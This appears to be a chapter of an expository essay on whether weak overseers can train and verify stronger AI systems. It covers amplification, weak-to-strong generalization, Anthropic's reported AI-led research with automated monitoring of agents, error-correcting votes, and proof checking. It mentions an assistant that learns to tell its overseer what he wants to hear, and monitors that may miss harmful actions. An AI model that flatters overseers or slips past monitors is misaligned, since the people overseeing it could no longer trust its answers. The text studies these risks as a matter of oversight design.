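If *r* is less than 1, the error rate settles at *d*/(1 − *r*) over successive generations. With *r* = ½ and *d* = 0.1 percent, for example, an error rate that starts below 0.2 percent never exceeds it. If *r* = 1, errors accumulate much as they do in Clark's example, and if *r* is greater than 1, they grow faster and faster. So it matters most whether each round of oversight removes more inherited errors than it creates.

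Combining answers could easily create more errors. Suppose an answer depends on ten smaller answers, and any wrong one makes the result wrong. If the assistant gets 1 percent of the small questions wrong, nearly 10 percent of the combined answers will be wrong. To bring *r* below 1, the person would have to catch about nine in ten of these errors. The person could also ask several copies of the assistant each small question and take a majority vote, or have two copies debate the answer.

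These remedies work badly against a mistake that every copy shares. If the assistant has learned to tell Hugh what he wants to hear, all its copies will do the same, and Hugh will be relying on them to find the problem. In AlphaZero, the results of finished games expose shared mistakes. Amplification has a similar check when people can test some of the answers, such as whether a bridge will hold or a program will run, but much less of one when nobody can recognize a right answer.

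### Learning from a weaker teacher

Amplification tries to make the overseer stronger. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), examines what happens if the overseer stays weak. Nobody can yet test this with people overseeing a machine that surpasses them at everything, so the group used a small language model in place of the person and a large one in place of the machine.

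Both models had already been through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. The experiment then had three steps:

1. The group finetuned the small model, meaning that they trained it further on one task, using correct labels. This produced the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor labeled new examples, getting some of them wrong, and the group finetuned the large model on those labels. They called it the strong student.
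3. For comparison, they finetuned the same large model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling.

They measured the outcome by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (strong ceiling − supervisor's score).

If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the ceiling is 80 percent and the student scores 70 percent, the PGR is 0.5. It is 0 if the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 if the flawed labels don't lower the student's score.

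The group used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude, and tested them on three kinds of task.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain finetuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
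| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size | Going through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which answers ChatGPT's human raters preferred | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% | First training the student on the conversations without the ratings |

In almost every case the student outperformed the supervisor that labeled its training data. The confidence method made the largest difference. It adds a term to the training objective that strengthens the student's confident predictions even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. It slightly hurt the performance of smaller students, and it did not help on every set of questions.

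The chess experiment also tested a chain like the one Christiano had in mind. The smallest model labeled puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which labeled them for a third, which labeled them for the largest. This worked better than having the smallest model teach the largest directly. But in preliminary trials, the same procedure helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on the preference task, so the results only weakly support the hope that a chain will correct its own errors.

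The plain method also did worst on the preference task, which is bad news because that task most resembles Hugh's job. A model trained on it is called a reward model, and developers use its scores to train AI assistants. If weak labels can't produce a good reward model, errors in the labels will affect everything trained with it. Burns and colleagues conclude that training on human ratings may work poorly for superhuman models without better methods. They suspect that pretrained models don't naturally represent which of two answers a rater would prefer. The extra training on conversations raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percent, but performance remained poor.

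### What the weak teacher contributes

The student's ability came from its pretraining, for which OpenAI used vastly more data and computing power than it had used for the supervisor. According to Burns and colleagues, the supervisor doesn't need to teach the student anything new, only to draw out what it already knows. These results therefore don't show that a GPT-2-level model can build something close to GPT-4.

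Some of their other results fit that account. At the largest model sizes, putting a few correctly labeled examples in the student's prompt worked about as well as plain finetuning on weak labels. They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict answers from a network's internal activity. Finetuning on weak labels, despite their errors, made the right answers easier for a probe to find. Probes were right 72 percent of the time on the original large model, 78 percent after it was finetuned on weak labels, and 82 percent after it was finetuned on correct ones.

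The large models may have read discussions of similar tasks during pretraining. To rule this out, the group ran a version with images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students had learned from pictures without labels. The students still recovered about 40 to 60 percent of the gap. So a weak supervisor can draw out abilities that a model didn't learn by reading about the task, but here too the model had acquired them before the supervisor was involved.

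AlphaZero is therefore better evidence than weak supervision that a builder can create a stronger successor, because AlphaZero's network began with no ability at any game. The OpenAI experiments are more relevant to whether a builder can use a stronger system that it already has. They also don't show how a builder could know that the system is better, because computing the PGR requires correct labels, which a weak supervisor doesn't have.

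### When the student copies the mistakes

A student trained on wrong labels reproduces some of them. Burns and colleagues found that their students agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. If the supervisor is right 70 percent of the time and the student agrees with it 80 percent of the time, they must make the same mistake in at least 10 percent of cases. Larger students agreed with the supervisor less, even though a larger network should be able to memorize errors more easily.

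A student can be more accurate than its teacher if it averages out the teacher's random errors. Suppose the teacher estimates some quantity, and each estimate is the truth plus a constant error *b* and a random error with mean zero and variance σ². The teacher's mean squared error is then *b*² + σ². A student that sees many such estimates and can't memorize the random errors will learn something close to the teacher's average, which still contains the constant error, so the student's mean squared error is about *b*². With *b* = 3 and σ = 4, the mean squared error falls from 25 to about 9.

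In this example, the student's improvement equals its average squared disagreement with the teacher, σ². *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proves a much more general result. The expected difference in error between student and teacher depends on how far their predictions diverge, and the student is more likely to outperform the teacher if it comes close to the teacher's posterior mean, which is roughly the average of the teachers that the same training could have produced. Making the student larger can guarantee this in some cases. Xu, Yao and colleagues also made the training objective less sensitive to the teacher's uncertainty, which consistently improved their students.

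The student doesn't have to be larger than the teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers a student with the same capacity and training rule as its teacher. Both are linear models, and the student learns from a small number *m* of examples labeled by the teacher, so it can recover the teacher's parameters only along the *m* directions those examples cover. It loses whatever lies outside those directions, and benefits if the lost part was mostly error.

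*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) calculates how large the gain can be in networks whose random first layer stays fixed and whose strength increases with width. For some simple targets, the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's. Ignoring constants, a teacher with an error of 0.01 would produce a student with an error of 0.0001. This matches an earlier lower bound on the student's error, so it is about the best a student of this kind can do. With other targets, or if training stops at a different time, the gain can be smaller or vanish.

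*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) also finds that timing matters, in a study of small image-processing networks. With plenty of data, the student corrects some of the teacher's wrong labels early in training but can get worse if training goes on too long. With little data, it memorizes noise, and the amount of data determines whether that does any harm. This is consistent with OpenAI's results, in which language models began fitting the supervisor's errors before finishing one pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment helped considerably, but OpenAI needed correct labels to identify it.

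These theories concern very simple models, and in the averaging example the student becomes more reliable at a task its teacher could already do but gains no new ability. They are still useful as a warning about human teachers, whose random mistakes tend to average out over many labels but whose shared biases don't. If raters are consistently too impressed by confident writing, a student will learn to write confidently even when it is wrong. Burns and colleagues add that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, because they learn from human writing, so human errors may be especially easy for them to imitate. The student models in their experiments had no such practice at imitating the small models that taught them, which may have made the results look better than they should.

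### How far AI systems now build their successors

AI companies already use their models to develop the next ones. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures on its own work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic grades each type of task on a scale from the research organization Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large pieces of the work under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as AI "leading" the work, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

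Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude was leading 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, but Claude had not reached AL5 in anything the company measured.

Anthropic's method is a reason for caution about these numbers. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reports that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades. A weakness shared by both models could affect both the evidence and the grades. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI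 R&D work* notes, and acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements.

AI leading a share of the tasks is also different from AI speeding up development as a whole. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and published its findings on November 5, 2026. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty.

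Most of this help came from AI assisting researchers rather than replacing them. In informal polls, employees using the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered without much thought and because one person's productivity is not the same as the company's. METR also cautioned that the benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement.

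The same bias probably affects the most impressive individual results. Clark reports that Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the training code for a small language model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code 2.9 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster. A person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Research judgment is harder to score than code speed. The Tom's Hardware article *anthropic warns ai self improvement could end in lost human control* describes a study in which the models proposed a better next step than the researcher 64 percent of the time. Anthropic had selected the 129 cases because there was room to improve on what the researcher did, so the study isn't a fair comparison of models and researchers.

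A benchmark called PostTrainBench comes closer to testing whether a machine can build a better machine. It gives an AI system a small pretrained model to train for a particular test. Clark reports that in April 2026 the best systems scored 25 to 28 percent, while versions trained by human experts scored 51 percent. Systems have improved since then, but Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish still summarized METR's report as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. His statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

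Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to verify.

For now, the builder is a group of people and machines, and people are checking a shrinking fraction of what the machines do. Raj reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any given time in August. An automatic monitor examined every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reached a person. The number of blocked actions is weak evidence of how many harmful ones the monitor let through.

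## Building a reliable system from unreliable parts

A builder that can't make better parts can sometimes still make a better system by having several parts do the same job and comparing their answers. In his 1952 lectures, published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann worked out when this succeeds. He wrote about idealized switches and neurons, but the same arithmetic applies to programs and language models.

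### A vote of three

Suppose three machines answer the same yes-or-no question, and each is wrong with probability *p*. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so that knowing one machine is wrong tells us nothing about the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two machines are wrong, or if all three are. A particular pair errs while the third machine is right with probability *p*²(1 − *p*), and there are three such pairs. All three err with probability *p*³. The majority is therefore wrong with probability

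3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If three machines each err 10 percent of the time, independently of one another, the majority errs 2.8 percent of the time. Voting reduces the error rate by a much larger factor when the machines are already accurate. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 falls to about 3 in a million, while an error rate of 40 percent falls only to about 35 percent. If the machines are wrong more than half the time, the majority errs more often than a single machine.

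Something has to count the votes, and von Neumann assumed that this device makes mistakes too. Suppose it reports the opposite of the majority with probability ε, and write *m* for 3*p*² − 2*p*³. The reported answer is wrong if the majority is wrong and the counter reports it correctly, or if the majority is right and the counter reverses it. The probability of this is

(1 − ε)*m* + ε(1 − *m*) = ε + (1 − 2ε)*m*.

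If each machine errs 10 percent of the time and the counter errs 1 percent of the time, the result is wrong 3.7 percent of the time. If the counter also errs 10 percent of the time, the result is wrong 12.2 percent of the time, so a single machine would be more reliable.

### The threshold

In a long computation, each stage passes its errors on to the next. Von Neumann therefore looked at what happens if the vote is repeated, with three copies of each result going into the next vote. If the counters err less than one time in six, and the first results are right more often than not, the error rate settles at

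½ (1 − √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))).

For small ε, the lasting error rate is barely more than ε itself. It is about 1.03 percent for a counter that errs 1 percent of the time, and about 11 percent for one that errs 8 percent of the time. But if ε is one sixth or more, the error rate climbs toward 50 percent, the same as a coin toss, however good the first results were. Above this threshold, each vote adds more errors than it removes. Amplification fails in the same way when oversight creates more mistakes than it repairs.

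The one-sixth limit applies to the easiest case, in which all three inputs should be the same. Most computation combines different inputs. When a machine adds two numbers, for example, a mistake in either one makes the sum wrong. Von Neumann's first method for protecting any network of this kind needs components that err less than 0.73 percent of the time. It also roughly triples the number of components for each additional step in the computation. At 160 steps, it would need more components than the number of electrons then thought to be in the universe.

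Von Neumann's second method replaces each wire with a bundle of thousands. A bundle means "yes" if more than 93 percent of its wires carry a pulse and "no" if fewer than 7 percent do, so no single component decides the answer. Between operations, voting devices take inputs from wires scattered across the bundle and bring the wires closer to agreement. With components that err 0.5 percent of the time, he estimated that a machine with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. Adding 25 percent more wires would make it about 1,600 times as reliable. He considered the method impractical with the technology of the time. The repair work must also continue while the machine is idle because, as Gács (1986) points out, stored information decays unless the system actively maintains it.

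### Long tasks

Voting is most valuable when a task has many steps and one mistake ruins the result. A system that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time has only about a 37 percent chance (0.999<sup>1000</sup>) of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake. If three independent copies vote on each step and the votes are always counted correctly, that chance rises to about 99.7 percent.

The copies have to vote at every step. If each copy did all 1,000 steps alone and they voted only on the final answers, at least two would be right 31 percent of the time, which is worse than using one copy. The counter also has to be much more reliable than the copies. If it errs once in 1,000 counts, the chance of success falls back to about 37 percent. Counting identical answers takes only a few lines of ordinary code, so a system made of language models can have a nearly perfect counter.

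### Boosting

A vote works best when the voters make different mistakes. Boosting is a way to train them so that they do.

In *The Strength of Weak Learnability* (1990), the computer scientist Robert Schapire proved that a learning algorithm whose rules are only slightly better than chance can be used to build a rule as accurate as one likes, given enough examples. On a yes-or-no question, each of the original rules might be right 60 percent of the time. Schapire's method trains one rule on ordinary examples, a second on a mixture that the first gets right exactly half the time, and a third on examples where the first two disagree. The three rules then decide by majority vote. If each rule's error rate is at most *p* on the examples chosen for it, the majority's error rate is at most 3*p*² − 2*p*³. The same formula applies to three independent machines, but Schapire did not have to assume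 independence. The builder can then combine three of these majorities in the same way, and repeat the process until the result is accurate enough.

AdaBoost, which Schapire published with Yoav Freund in 1997, is simpler and much more practical:

1. Give every training example the same weight.
2. Have the learning algorithm find a rule. Write ½ + γ<sub>*t*</sub> for the share of the total weight that lies on examples rule *t* gets right, so that γ<sub>*t*</sub> is its edge over guessing.
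3. Raise the weights of the examples that the rule got wrong until they make up half of the total.
4. Go back to step 2. After *T* rounds, let all the rules vote, with more votes for the rules that had a larger edge.

After step 3, the latest rule is no better than a guess on the reweighted examples, so the next one has to find something that it missed. Freund and Schapire proved that the share of training examples the final vote gets wrong is at most

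∏ √(1 − 4γ<sub>*t*</sub>²) ≤ exp(−2 Σ γ<sub>*t*</sub>²).

If every rule has an edge of at least 0.1, this is at most exp(−0.02*T*). After 346 rounds, that bound is below one in a thousand, so the vote must get all of 1,000 examples right.

The bound is useful only if the edge persists as the weights change. AdaBoost keeps shifting weight to the examples that earlier rules missed, and eventually there may be no rule that beats guessing on those. The edge is then zero, and more rounds don't help. For example, a spam filter that reads only subject lines can't separate two messages with the same subject, however AdaBoost weights them. Wrong labels also cause trouble, because AdaBoost treats a mislabeled example as a hard one and gives it more and more weight. The bound covers only the training examples, so a builder needs a separate argument, or a test on new data, to know how well the vote will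 do elsewhere.

Boosting can make a system more reliable, and it can also give the system an ability that none of its parts has. Suppose each rule can only compare a number with one cutoff, or always give the same answer. No single rule can pick out the numbers between 3 and 7. But a majority vote of "above 3", "below 7" and "always no" can, because it returns "yes" only when both comparisons hold.

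### Programs that fail together

Von Neumann himself called it unrealistic to assume that a component has the same chance of error whatever its inputs and history. If some inputs are harder than others, several components may fail on the same ones, and a vote won't correct those errors.

Even a modest overlap does a lot of damage. Suppose each of three machines errs 10 percent of the time, but half of those errors have a common cause that makes all three fail at once. The majority then errs about 5.8 percent of the time instead of 2.8 percent, and no number of extra machines will bring this below 5 percent. (A checker that repeats a test with fresh random numbers avoids the problem, because it creates the independence itself.)

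Software engineers have a version of the vote called N-version programming. Separate people write *N* programs to the same specification, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. The method assumes that people who work separately make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

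Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their results with those of another program that had already undergone several million tests.

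Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Copying doesn't seem to explain this, since the common faults found in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds its results. Others remembered that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is zero, but forgot that they also do if it is 180 degrees. The student with the most experience of this kind of programming wrote a program with several faults that other programs shared. It seems that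 some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that people tend to go wrong in the same places.

Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson objected that some of these critics had misdescribed it. The original paper had claimed only that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. The results support that claim, since a vote among these programs would still have caught many failures, but anyone who calculated its reliability by multiplying failure rates would have greatly overestimated it.

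Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) studied the same programs further and concluded that minor differences in how people develop software would probably do little to prevent shared failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the independence assumption at the reliability that life-critical software needs. If a system may fail only once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run a single copy for over 100,000 years before they could expect to see one failure, let alone learn whether failures coincide.

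### Language models that fail together

The cost of writing a program several times used to be a major obstacle to N-version programming. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions again because language models make extra versions cheap. But language models learn from much of the same text, which is a reason to expect them to share more mistakes than the 27 students did.

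*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on public benchmarks and found that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer agreed on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, although the two have no publicly stated connection. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, which is a problem for a builder who hopes to combine the best models available.

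*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Earlier research usually found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from other studies and a surprising event makes everybody's forecast wrong.

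To see what such a correlation costs, suppose *n* forecasters have errors that average zero, with the same variance σ² and a correlation ρ between each pair. The variance of their average error is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

With three forecasters and a correlation of 0.77, the typical error (the square root of the variance) falls by only about 8 percent. With a correlation of 0.2, it would fall by about 32 percent. Even an unlimited number of forecasters would reduce the error by only 12 percent if the correlation were 0.77.

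A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best model in it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. If 15 models were each right 80 percent of the time and failed independently, their majority would be right more than 99 percent of the time.

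### A million steps without a mistake

Surprisingly, given these results, a vote among copies of *one* language model has worked extremely well. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) describe MAKER, a system they developed at the AI lab of the technology company Cognizant. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2<sup>*D*</sup> − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575.

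Earlier tests had asked single models to write out the whole solution. The models did well with up to five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate soon fell to zero. MAKER asks the model for only one move per call. The model receives the current position, the previous move and a strategy, and returns the next move and the resulting position. That position then goes to the next call, so no call has to deal with a long history of earlier moves.

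For each move, MAKER keeps asking until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If a wrong answer comes up with probability *p*, which is less than one half, and the right answer has only one rival, the wrong answer wins with probability

*p*<sup>*k*</sup> / (*p*<sup>*k*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of getting a step wrong is about one in a million when the required lead *k* is two votes, and about one in a billion when it is three. A million-step task would succeed about 35 percent of the time with a lead of two and about 99.9 percent of the time with a lead of three. Since each extra vote in the lead makes errors about a thousand times rarer, *k* only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps.

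MAKER also throws away any response longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) or in the wrong format. In the experiment, about one in 1,000 short responses was wrong, compared with about one in ten of those over about 700 tokens. In these long responses, the reasoning had often become confused early on and then repeated itself.

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model even then, with *k* = 3. MAKER solved the puzzle without a mistake. It needed at least three responses per move, or more than three million in total, and the first three responses for each move accounted for nearly all of the cost. The small model was much cheaper than more advanced reasoning models and almost as accurate on single moves, so using one of those models instead would have cost thousands of dollars more.

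The cost depends heavily on how finely the task is divided. In a voting system where each call produces one move, the expected cost grows only slightly faster than the number of moves. But if each call had to produce 10,000 moves, with 99.9 percent accuracy per move, only about one response in 22,000 would be completely correct. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the run would then cost more than 10,000 times as much as it would with one move per call.

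### Why the puzzle was suitable

The prompt contained the whole strategy, which is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. Anyone who follows these rules will solve the puzzle without any insight, and a short program could do it too. Meyerson and colleagues accept this, and say they wanted to separate carrying out a plan from thinking of one. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) likewise describes the achievement as executing "a known plan".

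The steps were also small and similar, and the answers were short enough for the system to compare exactly. Most importantly, the model seldom repeated its mistakes. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 random steps, no step went wrong both times. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because at an error rate of one in 1,000, each run would have had only about ten mistakes.

Some steps in the full run were much harder than the rest, and one took 18 rounds of voting. In some responses, the model misread the list of disks on a peg, took the bottom disk for the top one, and proposed an illegal move. But these responses gave different resulting positions, so MAKER counted them as different answers, and the correct move eventually won. If the model had made this mistake more often than it found the right move, voting would probably have selected it. A few lines of code that reject illegal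 moves would have caught it immediately.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) presents a theory whose main principle is to divide a task and cross-check the pieces, with MAKER as an example. The theory doesn't cover general debates between language models, which are a much harder case than a vote on a disk's next position because the models can make confident, persuasive arguments that are wrong.

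### When reliability becomes capability

At 99.9 percent accuracy per move, the model on its own would solve the 20-disk puzzle less than once in 10<sup>455</sup> attempts, so in practice it can't do the task. MAKER can do it using only that model, a prompt and some ordinary code. Making each step reliable can therefore give the whole system a new capability, as long as the task divides into steps that the parts can already do.

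Voting picks the right answer only when it is more common than any wrong one, while a reliable check can find it even if only one model gives it. For 98.4 percent of the questions about Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly. Somebody who could reliably recognize correct answers could therefore have done much better than the majority or the best model. On the other 1.6 percent, every model was wrong, so no way of choosing among their answers would have helped.

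Somebody also has to find the steps, which people did for the puzzle. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had language models divide up multiplication problems themselves and vote on both the divisions and the answers. The system solved all of its five-digit problems and about 95 percent of its six-digit ones, much better than a single model did. Multiplication is an easy test, though, because schoolbooks explain how to break it into smaller sums. Nobody has a comparable method for breaking down the design of a better AI system.

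## How a weak checker can verify a stronger solver

A reliable check can do better than a vote, and the checker doesn't have to be able to find the answer itself. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole gave the factors of 2<sup>67</sup> − 1:

147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

According to a well-known story, Cole's search took him three years of Sundays. Anyone who can do long multiplication can confirm his answer in a few minutes without knowing how he found it.

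P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class of problems for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. Nearly all computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it.

### Checking a product without repeating the work

Sometimes the obvious check is to do the whole calculation again. Suppose a powerful computer reports that *C* is the product of two matrices *A* and *B*, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. The product has a million entries, and the ordinary method takes 1,000 multiplications for each, or a billion in all. (Faster methods exist, but they still cost far more than the check described here.)

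In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much cheaper test:

1. Make a column *r* of 1,000 numbers, tossing a coin to decide whether each is 0 or 1.
2. Multiply *B* by *r*, then multiply *A* by the result, to get *A*(*Br*).
3. Multiply *C* by *r*.
4. Accept *C* if the two results are the same, and reject it otherwise.

Multiplying a matrix by a column takes a million multiplications, and the test does this three times, so each check takes about three million. If *C* is right, the two results always agree, so the test is complete.

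But the test can accept a wrong product. Let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the computer reports a matrix *C* that has 51 instead of 50. If *r* is (1, 1), then *A*(*Br*) is (41, 93) and *Cr* is (41, 94), which exposes the error. If *r* is (1, 0), both results are (19, 43) and the test misses the error.

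The chance of missing an error is at most one half. If *C* is wrong, the difference *D* = *AB* − *C* has a nonzero entry *d* in some row *i* and column *j*. Row *i* of *Dr* is then *d* times *r*<sub>*j*</sub>, plus a sum that does not depend on *r*<sub>*j*</sub>. Whatever that sum is, at most one of the two possible values of *r*<sub>*j*</sub> can make the total zero, so the coin toss for *r*<sub>*j*</sub> exposes the error at least half the time.

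The probability that twenty checks with fresh coin tosses all miss an error is at most 1/2<sup>20</sup>, which is less than one in a million. Together the checks take about 60 million multiplications, or 6 percent as many as the ordinary method. The bound on the probability holds however clever the solver is, provided it can't predict the coin tosses.

### Proofs that a simple program can check

Freivalds' test relies on a special feature of matrix multiplication. Formal proof is much more general. A clever but untrusted prover writes the proof, and a small, fixed program checks each step. If line 12 of a proof is "*P*" and line 31 is "if *P* then *Q*", the prover may write "*Q*" on line 40. To check line 40, the program compares the symbols on the three lines. The check doesn't depend on what *P* and *Q* mean, or on why the prover included *Q*.

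The time needed to check a proof depends on the length of the finished proof, not on how many dead ends the prover explored. The proof can be enormous. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to show that however you split the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 into two groups, at least one group contains three numbers that satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*². Their proof filled 200 terabytes, far more than anyone could read, but each step was simple enough for a program to check. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark says in *Provably Safe AI* (2025) that a proof checker can be written in 300 lines of Python.

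Proof assistants, the programs that people use to write formal proofs, apply the same idea to their own code. Robin Milner and his colleagues developed one such design in the 1970s for a system called LCF. It treats "theorem" as a type of data that only a small part of the program, the kernel, can create. Each function in the kernel applies one rule of logic. The rest of the system may contain elaborate search tools, but they can make a theorem only by calling these functions. A bug in a search tool may keep it from finding a proof, but can't cause the system to accept a false statement as proved. The kernel can be very short, about 400 lines in HOL Light, a descendant of LCF. Other proof assistants, such as Lean, produce a complete record of each proof, so that a checker written by someone else can check it again.

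This arrangement suits language models, which are inventive but often wrong. Tegmark reports that their success rate at proving existing programs correct rose from 68 to 96 percent within a year. When they had to write both the program and the proof from a person's specification, they succeeded 82 percent of the time in the language Dafny, 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean. Even the lowest of these rates is useful, because a failed proof wastes only computing time. In a generate-and-test search, a proof checker passes almost no bad candidates, as long as the specification is right.

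### Programs that arrive with a proof

Computers often have to run programs from strangers. In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University proposed that the supplier of a program should also supply a proof that it is safe. They called this proof-carrying code, and it works as follows:

1. The owner of the receiving computer publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that programs may read only certain parts of the memory.
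2. The supplier writes a program and a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The receiving computer works out, from the program itself, exactly what the proof has to establish. If the program reads item *i* from a list of *n* items, for example, the proof must establish that *i* is between 1 and *n* whenever this happens.
4. A proof checker goes through the proof. If it is valid, the program can run without further safety checks.

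Without the third step, a dishonest supplier could attach a valid proof of something else. The step also protects against tampering. If somebody alters the program in transit, the receiving computer will usually work out a different requirement, which the old proof doesn't prove. If the proof is still valid, the altered program is safe too.

Necula and Lee tried this on small programs that decide which network traffic a computer should accept. Checking a proof took milliseconds, and the programs then ran faster than comparable ones that needed safety checks during execution.

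The supplier does the difficult work and is in the best position to know why the program is safe. But a gate that requires proof will be incomplete, even if it is sound. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that an AI system that must prove every action safe can't take a safe action if the proof would be too complex.

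### What the halting problem and Rice's theorem forbid

The halting problem is the question of whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can answer this question correctly, in finite time, for every program and every input. His proof is the usual basis for a common objection, that computer science has already ruled out verifying programs.

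To see why, suppose such a program exists and call it *H*. We could then write a program *D* that takes any program *p* as input and uses *H* to determine whether *p* halts when given its own text. *D* runs forever if *H* outputs "halts", and stops if *H* outputs "doesn't halt". If we run *D* on its own text, it does the opposite of what *H* predicts, so *H* is wrong about *D*.

In 1953, Henry Rice extended this result to every property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. No program can correctly decide, for all programs, which ones have such a property. The theorem doesn't apply to facts about a program's text, such as its length. Gumbau Mezquita notes that it does apply to safety, because safety depends on what a system does.

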